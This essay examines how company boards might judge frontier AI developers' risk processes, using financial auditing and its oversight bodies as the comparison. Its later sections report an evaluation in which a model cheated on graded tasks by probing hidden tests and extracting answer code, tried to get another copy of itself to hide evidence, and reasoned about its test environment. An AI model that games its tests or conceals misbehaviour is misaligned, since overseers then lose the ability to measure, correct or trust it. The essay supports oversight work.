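# How boards can judge whether an AI company's risk processes are adequate when no settled external standard exists

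## What does it mean to judge a risk process adequate?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a written policy on how it looks for severe risks in its models and what it does about them, and directors are supposed to oversee that work. Before the company releases a new model, management may tell directors that it followed the policy: staff ran the tests, the results stayed under the limits, and the responsible executives signed off. This is useful to know, but directors still have to decide whether the work was good enough, and they have no settled outside standard to compare it with.

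*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier developer, or developer for short, is a company that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends what they can do.

A safety framework is the developer's own policy on severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines it as a policy that outlines the company's risk management practices and justifies how they keep risk at an acceptable level. Most frameworks name a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. The company runs evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. An evaluation tests what a model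 can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. Frameworks differ a good deal. All twelve compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) include safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development.

The safety committee is the group of directors responsible for overseeing AI risk, whatever the company calls it. OpenAI's is the Safety and Security Committee. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined it in September 2026, and his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) describes its role as overseeing risk management at the company.

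### Four questions

"Was the process good enough?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Does a process exist?
2. Does the company follow it?
3. Does it work? That is, does it find the dangers it is there to find, and reduce them by as much as the company believes?
4. Is the risk that remains acceptable?

Whether a risk process exists, whether staff follow it, and whether it works are separate questions, but answering one can make another seem settled. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes that contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse after release. A reader can conclude from it that a process exists. A board would need records and interviews to learn whether staff follow the process, and experiments, including experiments on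 the company's own tests, to learn whether it works.

An experiment alone cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable. That judgment requires an estimate of the remaining risk and a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk the company says it will accept, ideally given as a probability and a severity. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that no universal standard of acceptable risk exists, so each developer picks its own. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by reference to what competitors have already deployed. Under that approach, the acceptable level can rise when a competitor releases something more dangerous.

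Alaga et al. divide these questions slightly differently, grading a framework on whether it would keep risk acceptable if the company adhered to it, whether the company will adhere to it, and whether third parties can give assurance of both. The first criterion combines effectiveness and acceptability. A board should probably judge these separately, because different people are competent to assess them. A biologist and a test engineer can estimate roughly how far a safeguard reduces the danger, but neither has special authority on how much danger the public should bear.

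An invented case shows how the answers can differ. A developer's framework has a threshold close to one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological weapon. To test for this under the invented framework, biologists write 200 questions about laboratory problems, and a model that gets 60 percent right counts as over the threshold. Staff must run the test in the month before release, and the head of safety must sign the result. They run it on time, the model scores 48 percent, the head of safety signs, and the company releases the model with its ordinary safeguards. The company has a process and followed every step.

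But the testers put each question to the model once and marked every refusal as a wrong answer. Someone who wanted the information would reword the question until the model stopped refusing, try several times, and give the model a search tool. When an outside group does this, the model scores 74 percent, which means it was over the threshold all along. Nobody broke a rule, because the framework fixed the questions and the pass mark but not how hard the testers should try.

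Now suppose that a careful estimate puts the added chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people at one in 1,000 a year. (Alaga et al. use 10,000 deaths as one lower bound for "catastrophic".) That is an average of ten deaths a year, but nearly every year would have none and a very few would have thousands. If anyone had asked the directors, they would have accepted a chance of at most one in 10,000 a year. The release carries ten times that risk.

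Even after the test is fixed, the process can work as designed and still leave too much risk. Suppose the company now tests properly, sees that the model is over the threshold, and switches on a stronger safeguard that removes 80 percent of the added risk, as intended. The chance falls to one in 5,000, which is still double what the directors would have tolerated. Real estimates are much less certain than these round numbers, and some people would refuse to give one. That makes it harder to judge whether a risk is acceptable, but the company takes a position on that whenever it releases a model.

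Anthropic had similar but milder problems. In October 2024 it published a list of points on which it had fallen short of its framework in the first year. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for eliciting a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

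Anthropic's late tests breached its procedure, though it says the extra days made them better. The missing techniques matter more to a director, because a test without them can understate what a model can do even if staff finish it on time. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. That may well be right, but the company was assessing itself. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. There is a reasonable case for that change, but it also means that a developer can resolve a breach by rewriting the rule, so that compliance no longer means meeting the same standard as the year before.

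### Compliance and adequacy

Homewood and colleagues name two kinds of outside review that a board might ask for. In a compliance review, an independent party assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. An adequacy review examines whether the framework, and the way the company implements it, are adequate for mitigating the risks. This requires the reviewer to judge whether the process works and also, even if the reviewer doesn't admit it, how much remaining risk is acceptable, because a process can only be adequate relative to some level of risk.

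Anthropic's July 2026 policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to check whether it kept its main procedural commitments. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also wants outside experts to comment publicly on its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. These experts would address the strength of the reasoning and the overall level of risk, which is much closer to judging adequacy. Anthropic calls this an experiment and writes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

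Compliance still matters. A good framework protects nobody if staff ignore it, and an adequacy review that looked only at the document would assess only what the company has promised to do. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to improve behaviour, partly because people tend to perform better when they know an audit is coming, and partly because employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. A reviewer can carry out a compliance review fairly mechanically, for instance by turning the framework into a list of controls and checking each one.

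A clean result can mislead a director who reads more into it than it shows. Homewood and colleagues warn of a false sense of security when a reviewer wrongly finds a company compliant. In the invented case above, a correct finding would have had the same effect. They also warn that some commitments are so vague that checking them becomes a box-ticking exercise, and cite OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, in which the company called its own risk thresholds "speculative". Companies also have an incentive to write less demanding frameworks, because those are easier to pass.

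Matching the best of its competitors doesn't guarantee that a company's risk process is adequate. Alaga and colleagues want graders to judge how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptable, which may not correspond to current best practice. They write that an ideal framework might lean towards training no frontier models at all until someone can formally verify that they are safe. Christiano writes that the industry in general, OpenAI included, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI systems to an acceptable level. If he is right, a company could match all its peers and still fall short, though this is one person's judgement and he calls his own forecast of the timing extremely uncertain.

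### Why directors cannot settle it alone

A safety committee could in principle judge for itself whether a risk process is adequate, but its members are part-time, and almost everything they know about the models comes from the people whose work they are judging. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the staff who implement a framework and everyone else, including the board of directors.

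Under Anthropic's procedure, management has ordinarily already decided whether a risk assessment is adequate by the time directors receive it. Internal experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" on adequacy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body, then receive the decision, the report and the internal criticism, which is useful because it shows directors where staff disagreed. The two bodies must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

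This can go wrong even when management is honest. Brundage and colleagues point to commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early, and to groupthink, where close-knit teams stop voicing doubts. A board paper would look much the same whether or not these problems had affected the work. In the biological case, the directors would have seen a score of 48 against a limit of 60, and could not have told from those two numbers that the testers asked each question only once. Finding that out requires biologists, engineers, access to the model and a lot of time.

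A company can put experts on the committee, as OpenAI has with Christiano. This should help, because an expert would know to ask how hard the testers tried. But the expert would still rely on the company's staff for the answer, and could hardly repeat the experiments between meetings. Christiano himself writes that the rest of the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

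### The parts of an external measure

An external measure is a standard, rating or finding about a company's risk process that the company did not write. Directors can rely on one as they would on an audit opinion only if it has written criteria, an independent examiner with access to the evidence, and a body that approves and disciplines examiners.

Criteria are the written requirements that an examiner compares its findings with. In the biological case, a criterion might require testers to give the model several attempts and the tools that a real user would have, and to work around refusals. Without such a criterion, one competent examiner could call the single-attempt test sensible and another could call it worthless, and the directors would have no basis for choosing between them. Criteria could also set a limit on the remaining risk. If they don't, the company and its board still have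 to decide how much risk to accept, however good the examiner is.

The examiner has to be independent and to see what outsiders cannot. In the invented case, someone who read only the published framework would have found a clear threshold, a deadline and a named person to sign, but would have missed the flaw, which was in the test records. Assurance, meaning how confident readers can be in the examiner's conclusion, also depends on access. The more an examiner takes the company's word, the less the conclusion adds to what management has already told the board.

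The examiner also needs a supervising body, because directors who cannot judge the company's tests can hardly judge the examiner's work either, and the company usually chooses the examiner and often pays it. Somebody else has to establish that the examiner is competent and penalize leniency. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

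Existing outside checks on developers tend to have only one of the parts. A rating from an outside body has criteria but rests mostly on public documents. An assessor such as METR or Apollo Research, which tests models or examines a developer's practices, may see more, but usually under a private contract. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the voluntary accord six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 covers audits and board oversight. Seven months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) had found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks remained limited, in part because there were no standardised external audits.

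## What do audit committees rely on when they judge financial controls?

Directors of listed American companies can judge financial reporting with the help of written criteria, an independent auditor and a body that supervises the auditor. These directors are part-time too, and few of them could check a large company's accounts themselves, so they rely on other people for most of the work. They choose the auditor, read its findings and make management fix any problems.

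Much of today's arrangement comes from the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The Act defines an audit committee as a group of directors that the board sets up to oversee the company's accounting, financial reporting and the audits of its financial statements. If a company has no such group, the whole board counts as the committee.

### The accounting rules and the auditor

The criteria for the accounts come from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit body. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, has the legal power to set accounting rules for listed companies, but since 1973 it has mostly left this to FASB and recognised FASB's rules. FASB publishes drafts of its rules and takes public comments before it votes. Some of the rules are quite specific. For example, a company may record revenue only when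 the customer gets control of the goods. If a contract gives the customer control of a machine on delivery, and the machine is still on a truck on 31 December, the sale belongs in the next year.

An independent accounting firm then examines the accounts and gives an opinion on whether they follow the rules. Section 301 of the Act makes the audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing that firm, and requires every committee member to be independent, according to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher. The SEC's rule under section 301 also gives the committee authority and funding to hire its own advisers, and requires a procedure for handling complaints about the company's accounting. *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires stock exchanges to refuse to list a company that does not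 comply.

Before 2002, management often hired the auditor in practice. Saylor Academy's *Oversight, Compliance, and Risk Management*, a textbook chapter, describes the change as replacing the auditor's relationship with management with one with the audit committee. The company still pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest is smaller but remains.

Under the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, the auditor must also report certain things to the committee without being asked. These include the company's critical accounting policies, any alternative treatments the auditor has discussed with management, what difference those alternatives would make, and which treatment the auditor prefers. A director who knows little about accounting can therefore see where the auditor and the executives disagree, and ask both why.

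### Reports on internal control

A company's annual accounts depend on thousands of routine steps, and a mistake in any of them can end up in the published figures. An internal control over financial reporting is a procedure that prevents such mistakes or catches them before publication. For example, a second person might have to approve each large payment, or someone might compare the company's cash records with its bank statements every month.

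Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify in each periodic report that they are responsible for financial controls and have evaluated them. They must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about serious faults in the controls and any fraud, however small, that involves someone with a significant role in them. Section 404 requires management to assess the controls in the annual report. At most larger companies, the auditor must then test the controls and give its own opinion. Many smaller and newly listed companies are exempt from the auditor requirement because of its cost.

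Management and the auditor need criteria for this too, since accounting rules cover what goes into the accounts and have little to say about how a company should organise the work. Nearly all large US companies use *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, which the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO) published in 1992 and revised in 2013. COSO is a joint body of five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Its framework has five components:

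- the control environment, which includes the integrity of senior managers and the board's independence from them
- risk assessment
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations
- information and communication
- monitoring of whether the controls still work

The revised version has 17 principles across these components. A company's controls count as effective only if all five components and the relevant principles are present, working and operating together.

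Under the SEC's 2003 rule, management can choose any suitable, recognised framework from a body that followed due process, including public comment. The SEC said that COSO's framework qualified, but no law requires companies to use it. COSO's principles are much looser than the accounting rules. One principle is that the company should show a commitment to integrity and ethical values, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether it has. This works partly because the framework is used alongside a much more definite test, which is whether a wrong number could get into the accounts.

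### A control fails

An invented manufacturer makes a pre-tax profit of $100 million a year. Its contracts give customers control of a machine on delivery. Salespeople are keen to meet their annual targets in the last week of December, so the company has a control that requires a finance clerk to compare each invoice with the carrier's delivery record before anyone records the sale. The auditor picks 60 sales from that week and finds that nobody made the comparison for nine of them. Two of those nine machines arrived in January, and together they had added $400,000 to December's profit.

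An error is material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Auditors often start from about 5 percent of pre-tax profit, which here is $5 million, so $400,000 is small by that measure. In 1999, though, the SEC warned against relying on a percentage alone.

When a control fails, the auditor has to consider how large an error could have got past it, as well as how large an error did. A failure that let through only a small error can still be serious. The auditing standard has three grades. A control is deficient if its design or operation does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements in time. A deficiency, or several together, is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would get through. A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting.

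Profit on sales in the last week of December was $16 million, more than three times the $5 million. Management argues that a second control would have caught any large error, because each January the chief accountant compares total recorded sales with total deliveries. If that control worked, the auditor might class the skipped comparisons as a deficiency or a significant deficiency. But the auditor tests it and finds that the chief accountant took the delivery total from the sales department's own spreadsheet, so the two totals would have agreed even if the salespeople had booked every sale too early. The auditor therefore classes the problem as a material weakness.

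The auditor must tell the audit committee about the weakness in writing before issuing its report. Management can no longer report that the controls are effective and must describe the weakness in the annual report. The auditor gives an adverse opinion on the controls, and any investor can read that opinion. The accounts may still get a clean opinion if the company corrects the error and the auditor checks the late December sales directly with the carrier.

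The committee then asks management for a repair plan. Here the plan would have to cover who makes the comparison when the clerk is overloaded and how the company will get the January figures from the carrier. The auditor will normally want to see the new controls operate for some time before it agrees that the weakness is gone, which can take months for a control that matters most at the end of a quarter. If the auditor had classified the problem as a significant deficiency instead, the committee would still have heard about it, but the company would not ordinarily have had to tell the public.

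Someone whom management did not choose classified how serious the skipped comparison was, using definitions from outside the company, so the directors did not have to work it out for themselves. The classification was still open to argument, because deciding what counts as a "reasonable possibility" takes judgement. By contrast, when Anthropic fell short of its own framework, the company judged how serious its own lapses were.

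### When an examiner has to refuse

Accountants also examine things other than accounts, such as a company's reported carbon emissions. The general international standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose auditing standards many countries use. An accountant who wanted to give assurance on an AI company's risk process would probably start with this standard.

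Before accepting a job under ISAE 3000, the examiner must establish that suitable criteria exist and that the report's readers will be able to see them. The IAASB sets five requirements for suitability. The single-attempt biological test from the previous section's invented case can illustrate them.

- **Relevance.** The criteria must produce information that helps the intended readers decide something. The number of tests that staff ran last year would not help directors decide whether to release a model.
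- **Completeness.** The criteria must not leave out factors that could reasonably affect those decisions. The invented framework left out how hard the testers should try, so it fails.
- **Reliability.** Different examiners in similar circumstances must get reasonably consistent results. If the framework told staff to make "appropriate efforts" to get round refusals, one examiner might accept a single attempt and another might demand fifty.
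- **Neutrality.** The criteria must be free from bias. A company that saw its model score 48 and then chose a limit of 60 would have trouble here.
- **Understandability.** The intended readers must be able to understand the resulting information. If those readers are directors, a table of raw scores with no account of what they imply would probably fail.

The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. Unless something indicates otherwise, it presumes that criteria are suitable if they meet the readers' needs and come from law or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent process. COSO's framework gets this kind of treatment. The IAASB also allows a company to write criteria for a particular engagement, but does not presume that they are suitable. They are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading report, and the IAASB thinks it desirable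 for the readers or whoever commissioned the work to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes.

If suitable criteria are missing and the parties cannot fix this, the examiner must decline the assurance engagement unless the law requires it. An examiner who is legally required to accept may not claim to have followed ISAE 3000. An examiner who discovers the problem partway through must consider withdrawing, and one who continues must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. The examiner can instead advise the company, or carry out procedures agreed with the client and report the results. Such work can give a board facts and advice, but not an independent conclusion that the process meets a standard.

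ISAE 3000 also lets the examiner offer two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher level, the examiner states a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the examiner does less work and reports only whether they noticed anything that suggests a material misstatement. Directors who see "assurance" on a report's cover should check which level it provides.

### What a clean opinion leaves open

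Criteria can pass all five tests and still not demand much, because the tests concern whether people can measure something consistently and fairly. They don't say how much risk is acceptable. Financial audits have this limit as well. The auditor's standard opinion is that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's financial position. The auditor does not say that the company is well run, or that it will survive a bad year. (It must give a warning if it has substantial doubt that the company can keep going for the next year, but it bases this on the conditions it knows about.)

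The investment bank Lehman Brothers got a clean opinion from Ernst & Young in January 2008 and went bankrupt less than eight months later. Its published accounts showed $691 billion of assets and about $22.5 billion of shareholders' equity, so a fall of a little over 3 percent in the value of the assets would have wiped out the shareholders. The auditor had to judge whether the figures were fair, while the directors and regulators were responsible for deciding whether a bank should operate with so little equity.

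Lehman is an imperfect example, because the bankruptcy court's examiner found in 2010 that the bank had used a transaction called Repo 105 to move as much as $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter. He criticised Ernst & Young for not challenging this. But other banks failed without using anything comparable. Washington Mutual, whose 2007 accounts Deloitte had passed, collapsed ten days after Lehman because of its mortgage losses. Reports on internal control would not have helped much either, since they cover financial reporting. A bank that lends recklessly can still have effective controls over its reporting if it records the loans properly.

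Financial figures often rest on forecasts. A bank must estimate how much of its lending will not be repaid and deduct this from its profit. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of loans and would earn $250 million before counting losses. If its economists can defend any loss rate between 1 and 2 percent, it can report a profit anywhere from $50 million to $150 million. The auditor can test the data, challenge the assumptions and reject a figure outside that range, but cannot know which figure within the range will turn out to be right.

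The criteria for this estimate have also changed. Until the end of the 2010s, American banks recorded a loss only once it had probably already happened, and critics blamed this rule for hiding problems before 2008. In 2016 FASB told banks to estimate losses over the whole life of a loan instead, and large listed banks started doing so in 2020. A bank could report quite different reserves for the same loans the day after it switched rules.

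So an outside examination can still be possible when estimates are contested. Loan loss estimates are easier to check than estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because within a few years the borrowers either pay or don't, and the bank and its auditor can see how far off their estimates were. The IAASB notes that an examiner may have less objective evidence when the information concerns the future.

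### From 1933 to Enron

The American system took nearly seventy years to reach this form, and many of the steps were responses to scandals. After the stock market crash of 1929, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling securities to the public to have an independent accountant certify their accounts. Congress created the SEC the following year. Accountants still had no full set of rules to apply.

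In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not counted the stock or written to the customers who supposedly owed it money, because the profession didn't require them to. In 1939 the accountants' professional body made both procedures standard and began to issue bulletins on accounting practice. The SEC recommended in 1940 that a committee of outside directors nominate the auditor, and Congress made a similar arrangement compulsory in 2002.

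FASB took over writing accounting rules in 1973. In 1977, after hundreds of companies had admitted to questionable payments, many of them foreign bribes, Congress required listed companies to keep adequate internal accounting controls. The New York Stock Exchange required its listed companies to have audit committees from 1978. COSO's framework followed in 1992, so companies were legally required to keep adequate controls for about fifteen years before there was a widely accepted description of them.

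Enron, an energy trader, had most of these things. An accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school chaired its audit committee, and its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms. Enron still kept debts and losses out of its accounts by using partnerships that its own chief financial officer ran. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits since 1997 by more than half a billion dollars, and in December it went bankrupt.

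Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting the client. But a US Senate subcommittee that investigated Enron's directors in 2002 found that Andersen had told the audit committee as early as 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high-risk. The committee had the expertise to follow this up but did not press the matter.

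Nobody outside the profession effectively supervised Andersen. The big accounting firms inspected each other every three years, a system called peer review. Deloitte carried out the latest review of Andersen and reported, about a month after Enron's bankruptcy, that Andersen's quality controls were satisfactory. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury had been given faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm was left. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in July 2002, after WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted to billions of dollars of false accounting.

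### Who checks the auditors

The Act replaced peer review of the auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it to prevent another scandal like Enron or WorldCom, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* (2026). The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation outside the government, overseen by the SEC. A firm must register with it to audit a listed company. Congress gave it five full-time members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants, and barred them from taking a share of an accounting firm's profits. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so an auditor cannot punish the PCAOB by taking its business elsewhere.

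The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, which require firms to keep their working papers for at least seven years and to have a second qualified person review each audit. Every year it inspects each firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects the rest at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, then read the files. It can fine a firm, bar an individual from the profession or revoke a firm's registration.

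PCAOB staff found at least one serious deficiency in 34 percent of the audits they inspected in 2021, 40 percent in 2022, 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. For the four biggest American firms, the figure fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024. A deficiency is serious if the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed, whether or not the accounts were wrong. The percentages don't describe all audits, because inspectors mostly pick ones that look risky. Even so, auditors belong to a mature profession with detailed standards and a full-time inspector, and they still fall short in at least a fifth of inspected audits.

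Audit committees use these inspection findings. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 committee chairs in 2025, and according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, they found it particularly useful to track a firm's deficiencies over time and compare them with those of its rivals. But the public reports do not name the companies whose audits the inspectors examined, so a committee has to ask its auditor whether its own audit was among them. The PCAOB must also keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm addresses them within twelve months.

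The PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the limits on the SEC's power to remove those members. In July 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). Earlier that year, some in Congress had tried and failed to abolish the PCAOB and move its work into the SEC. In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, as the new chairman.

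The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million (Newsfile, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee*, 2026). The budget for inspections fell by $6 million and the budget for enforcement by $4 million, according to the law firm Gunderson Dettmer (*'A New Day at the PCAOB'*, 2026). In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). The board was still operating in late October, when Corso reported that it might change its rules to make twice-yearly reporting easier for companies (*PCAOB To Consider Easing Path To Semiannual Reporting*, 2026).

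The PCAOB's new leadership is reconsidering how inspections work. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that George Botic, a member and former acting chair, invited views on whether the PCAOB should formally define audit quality. The PCAOB had by then inspected audits for more than twenty years without a formal definition. Thomson Reuters reported in April that Logothetis also wants to amend a new standard on firms' quality controls, which some firms call too burdensome, while keeping its effective date of 15 December 2026.

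The PCAOB chair's main priority is to have inspectors use accounting firms' own assessments of which clients are risky, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He says this could allow the PCAOB to inspect more audits. But if a firm wrongly rates a client as safe, inspectors could be less likely to examine that client's audit.

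## What does a board overseeing frontier AI have instead?

A safety committee works mostly from the company's own documents: the safety framework, reports on particular models, and management's advice on whether to go ahead. It also receives some outside test results, but even the testers may not trust them, and the company can change the framework that directors compare the results with. The committee has no equivalent of accounting rules, an auditor who gives an opinion under them, or the PCAOB.

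### What reaches the directors

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

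Before a release, staff run automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk is left. The reports go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that the committee "may" oversee its judgements about whether a model's protections are sufficient, so it is unclear how many of these judgements the directors see. Paul Christiano, the committee's newest expert, also attends the board of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, according to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns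 of catastrophic risks*.

At Anthropic, the main document is the Risk Report, in which management explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic also gives the board quarterly updates on staff reports of suspected breaches, whether or not an investigation confirmed them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, gets regular briefings. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the reviewer. Reviewers get the report up to a week after the directors do and have 30 days to comment, so the directors may first read it without their comments. Anthropic says it will try to reverse the order.

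Both companies also publish a system card when they release a model, with details of the tests and safeguards.

The reports of suspected breaches are a bit like the accounting complaints an audit committee receives, and the Trust's say over reviewers is a bit like the committee's power to appoint the auditor. But an audit committee also learns how serious a failure is under definitions that the company did not write. OpenAI's newer framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, and allows a release only if the remaining risk is at an acceptable level. It gives no maximum probability for such an incident, so a director who is told that the risk is acceptable is getting management's opinion and has no limit to check it against.

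### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) published its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete successfully half the time. METR gives the model software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the successes and failures to find the horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance on a task that would take a person ten hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

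GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

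| Treatment of cheating attempts | What it assumes | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | The model could not have done the task honestly, or a result obtained by cheating is worthless | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | The model would have done about as well on these attempts as on its honest ones | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
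| Count as successes | The model could have done the task honestly, or only the result matters | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose, for example, that a task takes a person 20 hours and the model tries it ten times. It solves the task honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30 percent if METR counts cheating as failure, which is below the halfway mark. The rate rises above that mark, to 60 percent, if METR discards the cheating attempts, and to 80 percent if it counts them as successes.

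None of the three rules is silly. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants working software, but it can understate what the model is able to do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have managed without it. Counting it as success probably overstates ability, since copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. (It does show some skill at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which is a danger in itself, but these tasks aren't designed to measure that.)

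If the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, discarding the attempts in which it cheated will make it look more capable than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the 11.3-hour figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and below Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of both. METR said it did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a slightly different setup might have changed the figures again.

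Suppose a developer's framework required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. METR's standard method would put GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate and its whole confidence interval below that threshold, while either of the other methods would put the estimate above it. Unless the framework said in advance how to score cheating, management could choose the scoring method after seeing the results, and directors who saw only the first row of the table would think the answer was clear.

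METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. A director could reasonably take some comfort from this, because METR has tested many models and had no obvious reason to understate the danger. But the director should not cite the 11.3 hours as evidence, and should note that OpenAI supplied some of the evidence METR used instead. The trend is also weaker evidence about one model than a direct measurement would be, particularly if the worry is that this model breaks the trend.

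### Models that recognise tests

METR also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal misbehaviour. The incidents OpenAI described to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR still found this somewhat reassuring, because the misbehaviour was fairly obvious and OpenAI had caught it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse.

METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. This is plausible, since METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. If a board saw a chart of detected misbehaviour falling from one model to the next, it could not tell from the chart whether the new model behaved better or hid more. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle this with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the company's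 internal systems.

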